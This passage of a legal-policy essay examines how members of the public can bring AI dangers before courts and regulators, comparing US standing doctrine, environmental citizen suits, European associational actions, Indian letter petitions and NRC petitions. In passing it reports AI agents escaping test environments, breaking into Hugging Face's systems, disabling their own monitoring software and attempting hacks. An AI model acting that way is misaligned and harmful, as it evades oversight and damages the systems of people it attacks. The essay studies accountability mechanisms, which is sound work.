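Those figures will understate how many people tried to raise an alarm. California's annual report covers only incidents that the office "reviewed", and the office doesn't have to review what the public sends, so unread reports from outsiders could be left out. The attorney general's figures will include reports from covered employees but need not include warnings from contractors and other staff. To learn whether the channels work, a legislator would need to know how many reports came from each group, how many an official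 read, and how many led to a demand for documents, but SB 53 doesn't require any of those numbers.

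## When can a member of the public go to court over dangerous AI?

The Midas Project found that OpenAI appeared to have broken a promise, but SB 53 did not let the group sue the company. Other American laws also rarely let people sue over a danger that has not yet hurt them. In federal court, only someone the danger has harmed or is about to harm can sue, even if the authorities are doing little or nothing about it.

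This rule comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court set out the modern test of standing in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff must show three things:

1. Injury: she has suffered, or will imminently suffer, a real harm that affects her personally.
2. Causation: the harm can fairly be traced to the defendant's conduct.
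3. Redress: a ruling in her favour would probably repair or prevent the harm.

Judges normally apply the standing test before they consider the merits, so a plaintiff can be right about a danger and still lose. Even the federal government has to pass it. In April 2026, a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed the government's attempt to stop the state from suing oil companies, after the state argued that the government lacked standing, according to *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026).

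### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii lawyer who had worked on AI policy for several years, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025, representing himself. He wanted an order keeping the company's products out of Hawaii until it could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. In *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, Hunt called this a pause, not a permanent ban. He said he was asking only for measures that OpenAI had itself endorsed, such as devoting 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. Before suing, he had spent two years working with state legislators, whose bills to create an Office of AI Safety died early.

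OpenAI challenged the plaintiff's right to bring the case. It argued that public nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reported that the company also invoked the political question doctrine, under which judges leave some matters to Congress and the president.

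In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint on 17 September 2025 for lack of standing and did not rule on the political question. The judge applied the standing test one step at a time.

The judge found the harms too speculative to count as an injury. Hunt had written that professional jobs "could" face disruption, that tourism faced "potential" disruption, and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. The judge emphasized each of these words and held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Anyone who writes honestly about the risks of advanced AI has to use such words, because nobody knows which harms will happen.

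The harms would also affect Hunt in the same way as every other resident of Hawaii, and federal courts treat a grievance that everyone shares as a matter for elected officials. Hunt replied that his knowledge of AI safety and his record of advocacy set him apart. MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) quotes him as saying that Hawaii's own courts had already established "the exact legal framework" for the case. The judge answered that a federal court has to apply the stricter federal test. That test depends on what the plaintiff stands to lose, and the judge cited a 1988 appeals court ruling that a plaintiff's "computer expertise" was irrelevant to standing.

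On redress, the judge agreed with OpenAI that an order against one company would not remove the danger, since other companies with comparable systems could keep operating in Hawaii. An awkward consequence of this reasoning is that a company becomes harder to sue over a risk as more companies create the same risk.

Hunt's best precedent was *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, although it was unclear how much new rules would slow global warming. The Hawaii judge found that case different because Congress had authorised that type of challenge. When Congress gives someone a procedural right to protect a concrete interest, that person need not meet all the usual standards for redress and immediacy. No statute gave Hunt such a right. The Supreme Court also counted it in Massachusetts's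 favour that it was a state losing its own coastline to the sea.

The judge gave Hunt until 8 October to amend all but one of his claims. He filed an amended complaint and again asked for an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. On 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). Within a week, the company repeated its arguments that possible future harms were not an injury and that an order against it alone would not remedy them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). Public reporting does not make clear how this second attempt ended.

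### Who does get through the door

Hunt was an inexperienced litigant with a very broad claim, so his defeat alone is limited evidence, but other federal judges have reasoned the same way. In *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a judge in California dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity and reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". In July 2026, another California judge ruled against Google users who said that the company's Gemini assistant "could have" gathered sensitive details from their private messages. Inside Class Actions, a legal blog, concluded that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool actually did.

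Even a better-drafted complaint about catastrophic risk would struggle, because the plaintiff would have to say what will happen to her in particular and roughly when. She could argue that the risk is large enough. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm in place of certain harm, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

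Hugging Face would pass the test easily, because agents broke into its computers and it knows whose they were. Many people who say that a product has hurt them are already suing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses five new private complaints against OpenAI alongside eight from state attorneys general.

Some victims never learn that they were harmed. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2018 case about Facebook job advertisements that employers could show only to men. The women's lawyer explained that those who missed the ads were hard to identify as plaintiffs because a user doesn't know what she is not seeing. The same would be true of a company if an escaped AI agent entered its systems without leaving obvious damage.

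By contrast, the engineer whose test models keep switching off their monitoring software knows what is happening. But it has not injured her, so a federal court would almost certainly dismiss her case.

### Suing the agency instead

A person who can't sue the developer might try to make a regulator investigate it. The main obstacle is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing lethal injection in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration to act, arguing that nobody had approved the drugs for executions. When the agency refused, they asked the courts to review its refusal.

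The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The justices thought an agency was better placed than a court to judge whether a violation occurred, whether the agency could win, and whether its staff would be more useful elsewhere. They compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to charge someone. They also noted that an agency that declines to act is not coercing anyone, so there is less for a court to protect.

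This obstacle is separate from standing. A company hacked by AI agents would clearly be injured, but *Heckler* would still prevent it from forcing the Federal Trade Commission to open a case. The presumption against reviewing such decisions gives way when a statute tells the agency how to use its enforcement power. The justices also left open whether courts could review a general policy so extreme that it amounted to an agency abandoning its duties. A refusal to write new rules, the issue in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, is easier to challenge than a refusal to pursue a particular company.

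Congress has occasionally given people a way to go to court when an agency fails to act. Under federal campaign finance law, a person whose complaint the Federal Election Commission dismisses, or leaves undecided for 120 days, can ask a court to declare the commission's conduct unlawful. If the commission then fails to comply within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. These rights weakened in 2018, when the federal appeals court in Washington began declining to review dismissals that commissioners had justified as prosecutorial discretion.

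### How environmental law lets citizens sue

The citizen suit is the largest American experiment with relaxed standing. Congress introduced it in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and copied it into most later major environmental statutes. Under the Clean Water Act, a person whose interests may be harmed by a violation can sue a polluter for breaking its permit, or sue the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to perform a mandatory duty.

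Whether a person can sue an agency for ignoring their report depends heavily on how the law is worded. Under SB 53, California's disaster agency only "may review" what the public sends. If the law used "shall" instead and included a citizen-suit clause, a person whose report went unread could sue the agency.

The Clean Water Act also contains several restraints:

- The plaintiff must give the polluter, the federal agency and the state 60 days' notice before she sues.
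- She can't sue if the government has already begun a court case and is "diligently prosecuting" it.
- Any civil penalty goes to the US Treasury. A successful plaintiff can recover her legal costs, but she gets no bounty.
- Since a Supreme Court decision of 1987, she has had to allege in good faith that the violations are continuing or likely to recur.

The notice period gives the polluter time to fix the problem and the government time to take over. A warning can therefore work without a lawsuit, although such cases leave few records for researchers to count.

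*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) shows how the system works and how a company can try to get round it. Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina and exceeded its permit's limit for mercury 489 times between 1987 and 1995. After Friends of the Earth gave notice, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint, the company paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The trial judge held that the state's suit was not diligent prosecution and let the environmental groups go ahead with theirs. He later imposed a penalty of $405,800.

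Laidlaw then argued that the groups had no standing, since the trial judge had found no proof of harm to the environment. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that standing requires injury to the plaintiffs rather than to the environment. Local members had been injured because their reasonable fear of the mercury had stopped them swimming and fishing in the river. The court also accepted that a penalty paid to the Treasury could give them redress by deterring Laidlaw from polluting again.

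A citizen-suit statute can relax the standing requirement but can't abolish it. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court refused to let people sue merely because Congress had said that "any person" might do so. In 2021 it added, in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, that breaking a statute is not in itself an injury to the person suing. A federal citizen-suit law for AI would face the same limits. People who swim in a polluted river can point to a personal injury, whereas escaped AI agents threaten practically anyone with a computer connected to the internet. A plaintiff who bought extra security out of fear would probably fail, because the court held in 2013 that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that isn't imminent.

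### What citizen suits have added

Citizen suits could make enforcement worse if agencies did less because private groups were doing more. *Private Citizen Suits and Public Enforcement* (2010), by the economists Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack, found that private suits replaced some official activity and seemed to encourage some of the rest. Such evidence is hard to interpret because environmental groups choose their targets. If they sue where regulators are weak, low official enforcement may be the cause of a suit rather than its result.

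In 2010 Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil under the Clean Air Act over thousands of unauthorised emissions from its complex at Baytown, near Houston. In 2021 a judge ordered the company to pay $14.25 million, and the federal appeals court left that penalty in place in December 2024. State officials had known of the emissions and had taken some action, but the judge thought a much larger penalty was justified. The case took fourteen years. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so a suit this slow would end long after the model in question had gone out of use.

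The events after the Hugging Face attack offer a small test of whether private suits over AI deter public ones. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the legal nonprofit that sued OpenAI, dated its complaint 29 September 2026. The California Attorney General had already opened an investigation, and he sued over the same breach about seven weeks after LASST's complaint. The private suit evidently did not deter him, and there is no sign that it prompted his investigation.

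### Why pollution reports matter so much

Environmental groups can usually find violations in a polluter's own records. A company that discharges waste under a Clean Water Act permit must measure what it releases, compare the results with the permit's limits, and file regular public reports. An officer signs them, and a false entry can be a crime. In the early 1980s, when federal enforcement had declined, environmental groups began systematically reviewing these reports and suing companies whose figures showed violations. The Baytown plaintiffs also built much of their case on records that ExxonMobil had to keep and report.

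Such evidence makes a case cheap to prepare and hard for the company to defend. The law does not require proof of negligence, so a company that has reported 40 milligrams against a limit of 30 has more or less admitted the violation. The evidence also filters out worthless suits, because a group can check the numbers before it spends money on lawyers.

Nothing in AI law yet does the same job:

| What a Clean Water Act report provides | The closest thing under California's SB 53 |
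|---|---|
| A limit that a regulator has set in advance | A safety framework that the developer writes and can revise |
| Measurements on a fixed schedule, by a standard method | Tests that the developer chooses, published around releases |
| Results open to the public | Summaries open to the public; incident reports exempt from public records requests |
| Possible prosecution for a false entry | A civil penalty for misleading statements about catastrophic risk |

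The Midas Project's report of missing risk ratings is the closest thing in AI to a citizen's case built on public documents. Under a citizen-suit clause, the group could have given OpenAI 60 days' notice of a lawsuit, and the company might have found it easier to publish the ratings than to argue. But outsiders could not have used the clause to sue over the agents that escaped during testing, because OpenAI's records of them were private.

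A closer equivalent would be a public log of safety failures during training and testing. It could record each time an agent left its test environment, gained unauthorised access, or disabled its monitoring, and how long staff took to notice. OpenAI has already given California a count of its losses of control, so at least one developer can produce such a figure when an official asks. Developers could delay publishing details that would help an attacker, or give them only to the regulator.

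Such a log would be harder to trust than a water sample. Laboratories have a standard way to measure mercury, but developers don't agree on what counts as losing control. A company could also keep its numbers low by monitoring less. The law would have to set the definitions and the amount of monitoring required before anybody could treat a developer's own figures as an admission. The annual audits in Illinois might supply some of this, although the public won't see them in full.

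### State courts

Article III's standing requirement binds only federal courts, and each state decides who may sue in its own courts. Hunt sued in federal court but relied on Hawaiian cases about standing, which don't govern standing there. If he had sued in state court, OpenAI could probably have moved the case to federal court. But a federal judge who then found that he lacked standing would generally have had to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

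Suing in state court does not guarantee success. In March 2026, in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC*, a Vermont Superior Court judge chose to apply the federal test and refused an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its software. State judges respond to a specific threat much as federal judges do. A month later, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

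Private plaintiffs can also sue under California's unfair competition law, which the attorney general used against OpenAI. Until 2004 they didn't need to have suffered any injury. Now they must have lost money or property, though the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition if it diverts staff time and other resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The US Supreme Court took the opposite view of federal standing a year later, ruling that an organisation can't gain standing through such spending alone. An AI safety advocacy group therefore has a much better chance of establishing standing in California's state courts than in federal court.

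In November 2026 the consumer organisation Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in that court. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), contends that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they neither understand nor control. By suing five developers together, the groups have partly met the objection that defeated Hunt on redress. They support their account of rogue agents with news reports of incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. So far the suit has put known incidents before a judge but has not uncovered new ones. That could change if the case survives long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents.

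LASST's suit under the state's computer crime law is narrower. It relies on another state law, in force since January 2026, which stops companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes that law as concerning harm "to the plaintiff". The agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST, so OpenAI is likely to contest LASST's right to sue.

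### Associations in Europe

European law has tended to relax standing rules more for organisations than for individuals. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental rights, requires countries to give wide access to the courts to environmental groups that meet national criteria. The European Union applies a version of this to its own institutions. An environmental group that is independent, non-profit and more than two years old can ask the Commission to reconsider an act or omission that may breach environmental law. The Commission must reply with reasons by a deadline, and the group can then go to the EU's courts.

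The European Court of Human Rights extended the idea to climate change in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual members complained that Switzerland was doing too little to protect them from global warming. The court rejected the four women's complaints because none had shown that she was exposed to the effects of warming intensely enough to count as a victim. It allowed the association's complaint and found that Switzerland had violated its members' rights.

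This is nearly the reverse of the American approach, in which an association normally needs at least one member who could have sued alone. The Strasbourg judges reasoned that climate change affects so many people, including future generations, that collective action may be the only practical way to bring it before a court. To limit the number of cases, they required an association to be lawfully established, have a relevant purpose, and be qualified and representative enough to speak for the people at risk.

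Catastrophic AI risk is also widely shared, and it is hard to identify a particular victim in advance. But the judges tied their decision closely to climate change, which had decades of scientific consensus and a series of international commitments behind it. The case was also against a government, so a similar case about AI would have to show that a state had failed to protect people from developers. The court has not said that it would hear such a case.

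A more direct European route against the companies themselves is a representative action, which approved consumer organisations can bring to enforce the AI Act. They can seek an injunction when a breach may harm consumers' collective interests, without proving that anyone has suffered a loss. That makes this route more useful for prevention than anything Hunt had available. It is weak against unreleased models in a company's test environment, because it protects consumers and those models have none.

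### The argument over private suits for AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, written by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, makes the fullest case against letting private people enforce AI law. Goldberg and Hansen accept that people injured by AI should be able to claim compensation, but they object to suits by people who have lost nothing. Both work for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies, which is a reason to check their examples but not to dismiss them.

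Goldberg and Hansen's main example is an Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints, which lets people claim $1,000 or more for each violation. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs didn't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after, and then to more than 200. The hamburger chain White Castle faced a theoretical bill of $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints without proper disclosures. Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study of class actions under this law in which plaintiffs received $506 on average and their lawyers $11.5 million.

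These figures are good evidence that large fixed payments attract lawyers. They are weaker evidence that the claims were worthless, since there would also be a rush of cases if many companies had been breaking the law and nobody could previously make them stop. In 2024, Illinois dealt with the worst of the problem by limiting each person to a single recovery, without abolishing private suits. The Clean Water Act avoids the problem by sending penalties to the Treasury.

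Goldberg and Hansen's better argument is that an attorney general can exercise judgement. When an AI system goes wrong, the fault may lie with the developer, the business that deployed it or the user, and finding out which can take a long investigation. An attorney general can investigate before deciding whether to sue, and can let a company that acted in good faith correct its mistake. Goldberg and Hansen report that California's attorney general brought companies into compliance in 75 percent of the cases where his office sent a notice under the state's privacy law. A private lawyer has to sue before getting the documents. A notice period before private suits would still let companies correct mistakes, but it wouldn't give plaintiffs an attorney general's investigative powers.

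They assume that the government will act when it should. Under *Heckler*, nobody can generally force a federal agency to act, and an attorney general with limited staff will not pursue some good cases. The white paper is also mainly about consumer matters such as discrimination in insurance, where a mistake harms people one at a time and a regulator can learn from the early cases. Such matters are a poor guide to a danger whose first case might be a disaster.

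People who favour letting the public sue usually start from the problem of secrecy. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill that would make frontier developers pay for any catastrophic harm their models cause, whether or not they had been careless. The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because the evidence of carelessness is inside the company. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and the attorney general could also seek penalties. The threat of ruinous damages is meant to make developers more careful before they release a model.

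That incentive is limited because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs. The model bill also applies only after at least 100 people have died, 500 have been seriously injured, damage has reached $1 billion, or critical infrastructure has been significantly disrupted. The July attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on any reading of the public facts.

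Goldberg and Hansen would limit private suits to people with real injuries, and the Future of Life Institute would make it much easier for such people to win. The two positions are closer than their language suggests, because neither would help someone who wants a court to look at a dangerous model before it hurts anybody.

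## What happens when anyone can start a case with a letter?

Unlike Tamlyn Hunt, people in India can ask the Supreme Court to look into a danger without showing that it has hurt them. Since the late 1970s the court has treated some ordinary letters as formal petitions, and the writer needs no lawyer and pays no court fee. Many of the early letters concerned prisoners and bonded labourers. Their cases had little in common with one about a software company, but their mistreatment was also hard for outsiders to see, and the court found a way to send people in to look.

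Two American regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also accept petitions from anyone. The NRC receives far fewer than the Indian court does. Unlike the court, both agencies must answer them.

### From a letter to an investigation

Article 32 of India's constitution lets people go directly to the Supreme Court to enforce their fundamental rights. Judges at first expected the victim to bring the case, much as American federal courts still do. The court broadened this rule in December 1981 in *S.P. Gupta v. Union of India*, a dispute over the appointment and transfer of judges. Justice P.N. Bhagwati held that when poverty, disability or social disadvantage keeps people out of court, any member of the public acting in good faith may bring a case for them, including by letter. He excluded busybodies and anyone pursuing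 private profit or political ends.

The court had already acted on letters by then. In 1979 Sunil Batra, a prisoner sentenced to death and held in Delhi's Tihar jail, wrote to one of the judges that a warder had tortured another inmate to extort money from the man's relatives. The court appointed two lawyers and authorised them to visit the jail, read its documents and interview witnesses. The judges concluded that the injured man was telling the truth and rejected the innocent explanations prison staff had given for his injuries.

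The court used the same method on a larger scale in a case about stone quarries in Haryana, a state bordering Delhi. In February 1982 Bandhua Mukti Morcha, a group that campaigns against bonded labour, wrote to Justice Bhagwati about the quarry workers. Bonded labourers work to pay off loans on terms that ensure they never can, and their children may inherit the debt. According to the Asian Development Bank's case summary, *Bandhua Mukti Morcha vs. Union of India*, the workers had no shelter, clean water, latrines or medical care, and middlemen took a large part of their pay.

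The judges sent two lawyers to check the letter's claims, then two more investigators to study conditions across the district's quarries. The second pair reported at the end of June, about four months after the letter. Indian lawyers call these court-appointed fact-finders commissioners, and they are the main reason a letter can work. A poor complainant can't collect the evidence, and the organisation had no right to search a quarry, but a commissioner has the court's authority.

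The Supreme Court of India's *Bandhua Mukti Morcha Vs. Union of India & Ors* (1983) records several objections to this procedure, including that a letter isn't a petition, that the court had no power to appoint investigators, and that the investigators' reports relied on one-sided statements that nobody had cross-examined. The last objection is serious, and an AI company facing a similar inspection would certainly raise it. Bhagwati answered that the reports were only a starting point. Each side received a copy and could dispute the facts in a sworn statement. If the court had required each side to produce its own evidence, as usual, the quarry owners would have won because the workers had none.

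Some letters contained much less first-hand knowledge. In September 1982 a lawyer named Mukesh Advani sent a judge a newspaper cutting about bonded labourers in the quarries of another state, Madhya Pradesh. The court opened a case, as Desai (1985), who wrote the judgment, recounts. Advani did nothing beyond sending the cutting, and the official record lists him as "not present".

### What happened to the court's orders

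In December 1983 the court gave Haryana and the central government 21 directions about the Faridabad quarries. Haryana had six weeks to set up local committees to look for bonded labour. Other directions covered minimum wages, dust control, medical care, and at least two litres of drinking water for each worker.

Less than four months later, a labour minister told the Parliament of India (1984) that Haryana had reported no bonded labour. He mentioned the court's directions in the same answer.

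*Bandhua Mukti Morcha vs Union Of India And Ors* (Misra, 1991) describes what followed. The court sent a senior Labour Ministry official to identify bonded labourers and check whether its directions were being followed. The organisation then complained that the authorities were ignoring the directions, and asked the court to hold those responsible in contempt. The court appointed another investigator, who reported in February 1989. In January 1991 the ministry put the number of bonded labourers still waiting for rehabilitation at 523, while the organisation put it at 3,993. The court appointed a committee to settle the number, and the committee arrived at about 2,000.

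Nine years after the letter, investigators could still identify about 2,000 people whom the state had failed to help. Misra, by then chief justice, wrote that Haryana had not taken the court's intervention "in the proper spirit". He also admitted that any court would find such schemes hard to monitor, and that the Supreme Court was even less able to "keep track of the matter".

The letter exposed bonded labour that the state government had not reported. The court's orders were much less successful, partly because the judges relied on the officials whose inaction had led to the case. Orders in prison cases were easier to check. Supreme Court Observer's *On an Average, the Court Receives over 25,000 PILs a Year* identifies the first public interest case as a 1979 case about prisoners in Bihar who had been held awaiting trial for longer than the sentences they faced. A judge who orders a named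 prisoner's release can find out the next day whether the jail has obeyed, while checking an order to improve working conditions across a district takes repeated inspections.

These are among the court's most famous cases, so they probably give too favourable a picture of what a typical letter achieves.

### The 1988 guidelines

By the late 1980s the court was receiving more than 20,000 letters a year. In December 1988 its judges adopted rules for sorting them, and chief justices amended the rules in 1993 and 2003. The Supreme Court of India's *Compilation of Guidelines to be Followed for Entertaining Letters/Petitions* lists ten subjects that ordinarily qualify:

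- bonded labour;
- neglected children;
- unpaid minimum wages and other breaches of labour law, except in individual cases;
- complaints from prisoners;
- complaints that police refused to register a case, harassed someone or caused a death in custody;
- atrocities against women;
- harassment or torture of villagers from disadvantaged castes, tribes and classes;
- pollution, food adulteration, wildlife, heritage and "other matters of public importance";
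- complaints from riot victims;
- family pensions.

A letter about a dangerous AI model would have to come under "other matters of public importance". The guidelines exclude landlord-tenant disputes, university admissions, most employment matters in public service, and requests to speed up a case in another court.

Staff in the court's public interest litigation (PIL) cell read each letter first. If it falls under one of the ten subjects, they put it before a judge the chief justice has chosen for the task. Staff may also ask the authority concerned for a report before the judge sees the letter, according to the court's handbook. The judge then decides what happens next, and a bench may hear the case.

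If the letter doesn't qualify, staff may return it or file it away. A registrar, one of the court's senior administrators, has to approve filing it away, so a junior clerk can't do this alone. Since 2003 the court has also been able to forward letters to a High Court or another authority "without any comment whatsoever", and to ask a writer for a sworn statement when that isn't too burdensome.

The guidelines don't require anyone to give the letter writer reasons. In one case on the legal database Indian Kanoon, a prisoner awaiting trial wrote to the chief justice in March 2023. He had heard nothing by late April, so he filed an Indian freedom of information request asking what had happened to his letter and why nobody had replied. Lawyers who file formal petitions may not learn much more. *The Indian Supreme Court's identity crisis* (Khaitan, 2020) found that a bench typically decides 30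 to 60 admission matters a day and that judges often give no reason for admitting or dismissing a petition.

A letter to an Indian court starts as the weakest kind of trigger, since its writer can't demand an answer or challenge a refusal. But if a judge takes it up, the writer gains access to one of the most powerful courts in the world.

### 142,676 letters and five cases

A resident of Uttar Pradesh used the freedom of information law to ask how many letters the court had admitted. Deccan Herald published the answer:

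| Year | Letters | Letters the court treated as petitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 20,821 | 3 |
| 2009 | 20,904 | 1 |
| 2010 | 24,611 | 1 |
| 2011 | 35,026 | 0 |
| 2012 | 41,314 | 0 |

Over the five years, the court admitted about one letter in 28,500. It had no backlog when it replied, so its staff had disposed of more than a hundred letters a day in 2012, counting weekends.

The number of letters kept growing. Supreme Court Observer, a research project that follows the court, counted 61,061 in 2018 and 70,403 in 2019. The court has averaged about 200 formal public interest petitions a year, so letters make up 99 percent of the total, but they account for almost none of the cases that judges hear.

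More recent official figures count cases rather than letters, which are far more numerous. LatestLaws (2026) reports that 570 public interest cases began in 2025, the most in recent years, and that 3,525 were pending on 10 March 2026.

The admission rate in the table can't show that nearly all the letters were worthless, because a letter can be truthful and still count as a failure. The guidelines exclude a tenant's complaint that his landlord cheated him, even if it is true. Since 1993, the Supreme Court has sent prisoners' petitions for early release to the High Courts, even when the claim is good. Other letters may repeat a complaint already before the court.

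The quality of the letters doesn't easily explain the zeros either. More than 76,000 letters arrived in 2011 and 2012, from a country where deaths in police custody happened regularly and were an accepted subject for a letter. Very likely at least one described a real abuse that the guidelines cover. A change in how the court handled letters is a better explanation than a sudden change in who wrote them.

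Screening can also reject true reports when the gatekeeper relies on the accused. If court staff in 1982 had only asked Haryana about bonded labour, and received the answer it gave in 1984, they might well have closed the file. The court learned the truth because it sent its own people. Measuring how many letters are false would require a proper investigation of a random sample of rejected ones, and the court's published figures don't include one.

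The judges themselves worry about worthless cases. *Article 32 Being Misused In Recent Times* (Anjum 2026) reports that in November the court complained of "publicity interest" and "political interest" litigation and said that judges should stop frivolous cases early, if necessary by making the petitioner pay costs. The threat of costs may deter a politician with a lawyer, but it would be a poor way to filter letters from prisoners, who have no money and sometimes have the best information. Critics complain instead that judges choose the causes they like, a complaint people also make about Pakistan's Supreme Court.

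### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's duty to answer

Since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in 1975, any person has been able to ask it to modify, suspend or revoke a nuclear licence, or to take other enforcement action. People call these requests "2.206 petitions" after the section of the regulations that allows them. The petitioner doesn't need standing or a lawyer, but must state in writing the action she wants and the facts that justify it.

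The NRC's *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions* (2019) sets out how staff should handle each one:

1. Staff screen the petition. They exclude general opposition to nuclear power, claims without supporting facts and letters from mass mailing campaigns. They have to tell the sender why, and deal with the concern in another way.
2. A review board meets within three weeks of the petition's assignment to an office. A senior manager normally chairs it. If the petition asks for something urgent, such as shutting down a reactor, the board considers that first and as soon as possible.
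3. The petitioner hears the board's initial view and can respond at a public meeting. The company receives a copy of the petition and an invitation to the meeting.
4. Within 90 days, the agency aims either to accept the petition for full review or to send a closure letter explaining why it won't.
5. If it accepts, it aims to send the petitioner and the company a proposed decision within another 120 days. After they comment, a senior official issues a final decision with reasons.

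The board won't usually accept an issue that staff have already examined and resolved, unless the petitioner has significant new information. This is a sensible way to deal with repeat complaints, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the petitioner is a crank.

The NRC has a strong duty to answer petitioners, but they have only a weak right to challenge its answer. The agency's five commissioners may review a final decision within 25 days, but the NRC tells the public that they won't consider requests for review. Federal courts have also generally declined to review the agency's refusals, following *Heckler v. Chaney*.

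*Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process* (Ginsberg, 2018) counts the outcomes of 412 petitions since 1975. The NRC granted 95 of them, or 23 percent, at least in part. It denied another 51 but took some action that dealt with the problem, and denied the remaining 266 outright. Ginsberg was general counsel of the nuclear industry's trade association and presented the figures to show that the process works.

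But the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that the agency had issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions it received in fiscal years 2013 through 2016. Ginsberg argued that an order is the most extreme remedy and a poor test of success, which is fair, since an agency can fix a problem without one. But she also said that petitions often raise concerns the NRC has already found. If so, a petition can count as a success without telling the agency anything new, and her figures probably overstate how much the process detects.

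The auditors also found that staff had trouble applying the criteria for accepting a petition and missed some deadlines by weeks. Some staff reported spending more than 150 hours on a single petition. Petitioners complained that the same staff who had made an NRC decision also judged challenges to it.

A petition about the Indian Point nuclear plant, north of New York City, shows the value and the limits of written reasons. In October 2014 Paul Blanch, an engineer with long experience in the industry, petitioned the NRC about a plan to run a new high-pressure gas pipeline past the plant. He argued that the safety analysis understated the damage a rupture could do. The review board turned him down, and gas began to flow in early 2017.

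In February 2020 the agency's inspector general concluded that the board "did not accurately communicate its analytical work performed". A team of experts convened by the NRC agreed that the board had not documented its analysis as the rules then required. The team thought staff had overestimated how quickly the pipeline's operator could shut off the gas, but that the reactors would remain safe after a rupture. The last reactor closed in 2021 for other reasons.

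On that account, Blanch was right about the quality of the analysis but wrong, or at least unproven, about the danger. A count of petitions would show only that the NRC denied his. Because the board had to explain its decision, the inspector general could test its reasoning. Nobody can do the same for an Indian letter that staff put on file without comment. But getting Blanch's case reexamined took more than five years and depended on an inspector general willing to look.

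### Why the NRC gets so few petitions

The NRC received 412 petitions in more than four decades, about as many as the Indian court received in two days of 2019. India has a much larger population and its court covers a much wider range of subjects, but the NRC's rules also limit the number. A petitioner has to name a facility, request a particular action and supply facts, which organised groups can do but most people with a general fear of nuclear power can't. The NRC's *2.206 Petition Documents* lists petitions under consideration from groups such as Beyond Nuclear, Friends of the Earth and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace.

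The agency also publishes the petition with the petitioner's name and sends a copy to the company. This discourages frivolous complaints, but it would also discourage the engineer with the misbehaving test models. The NRC handles people like her through a separate allegations programme, which protects their identities as far as is practical. If someone asks for confidentiality in a petition, staff are supposed to explain the difference between the two processes and move the report to a suitable one.

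### Petitions about dangerous cars

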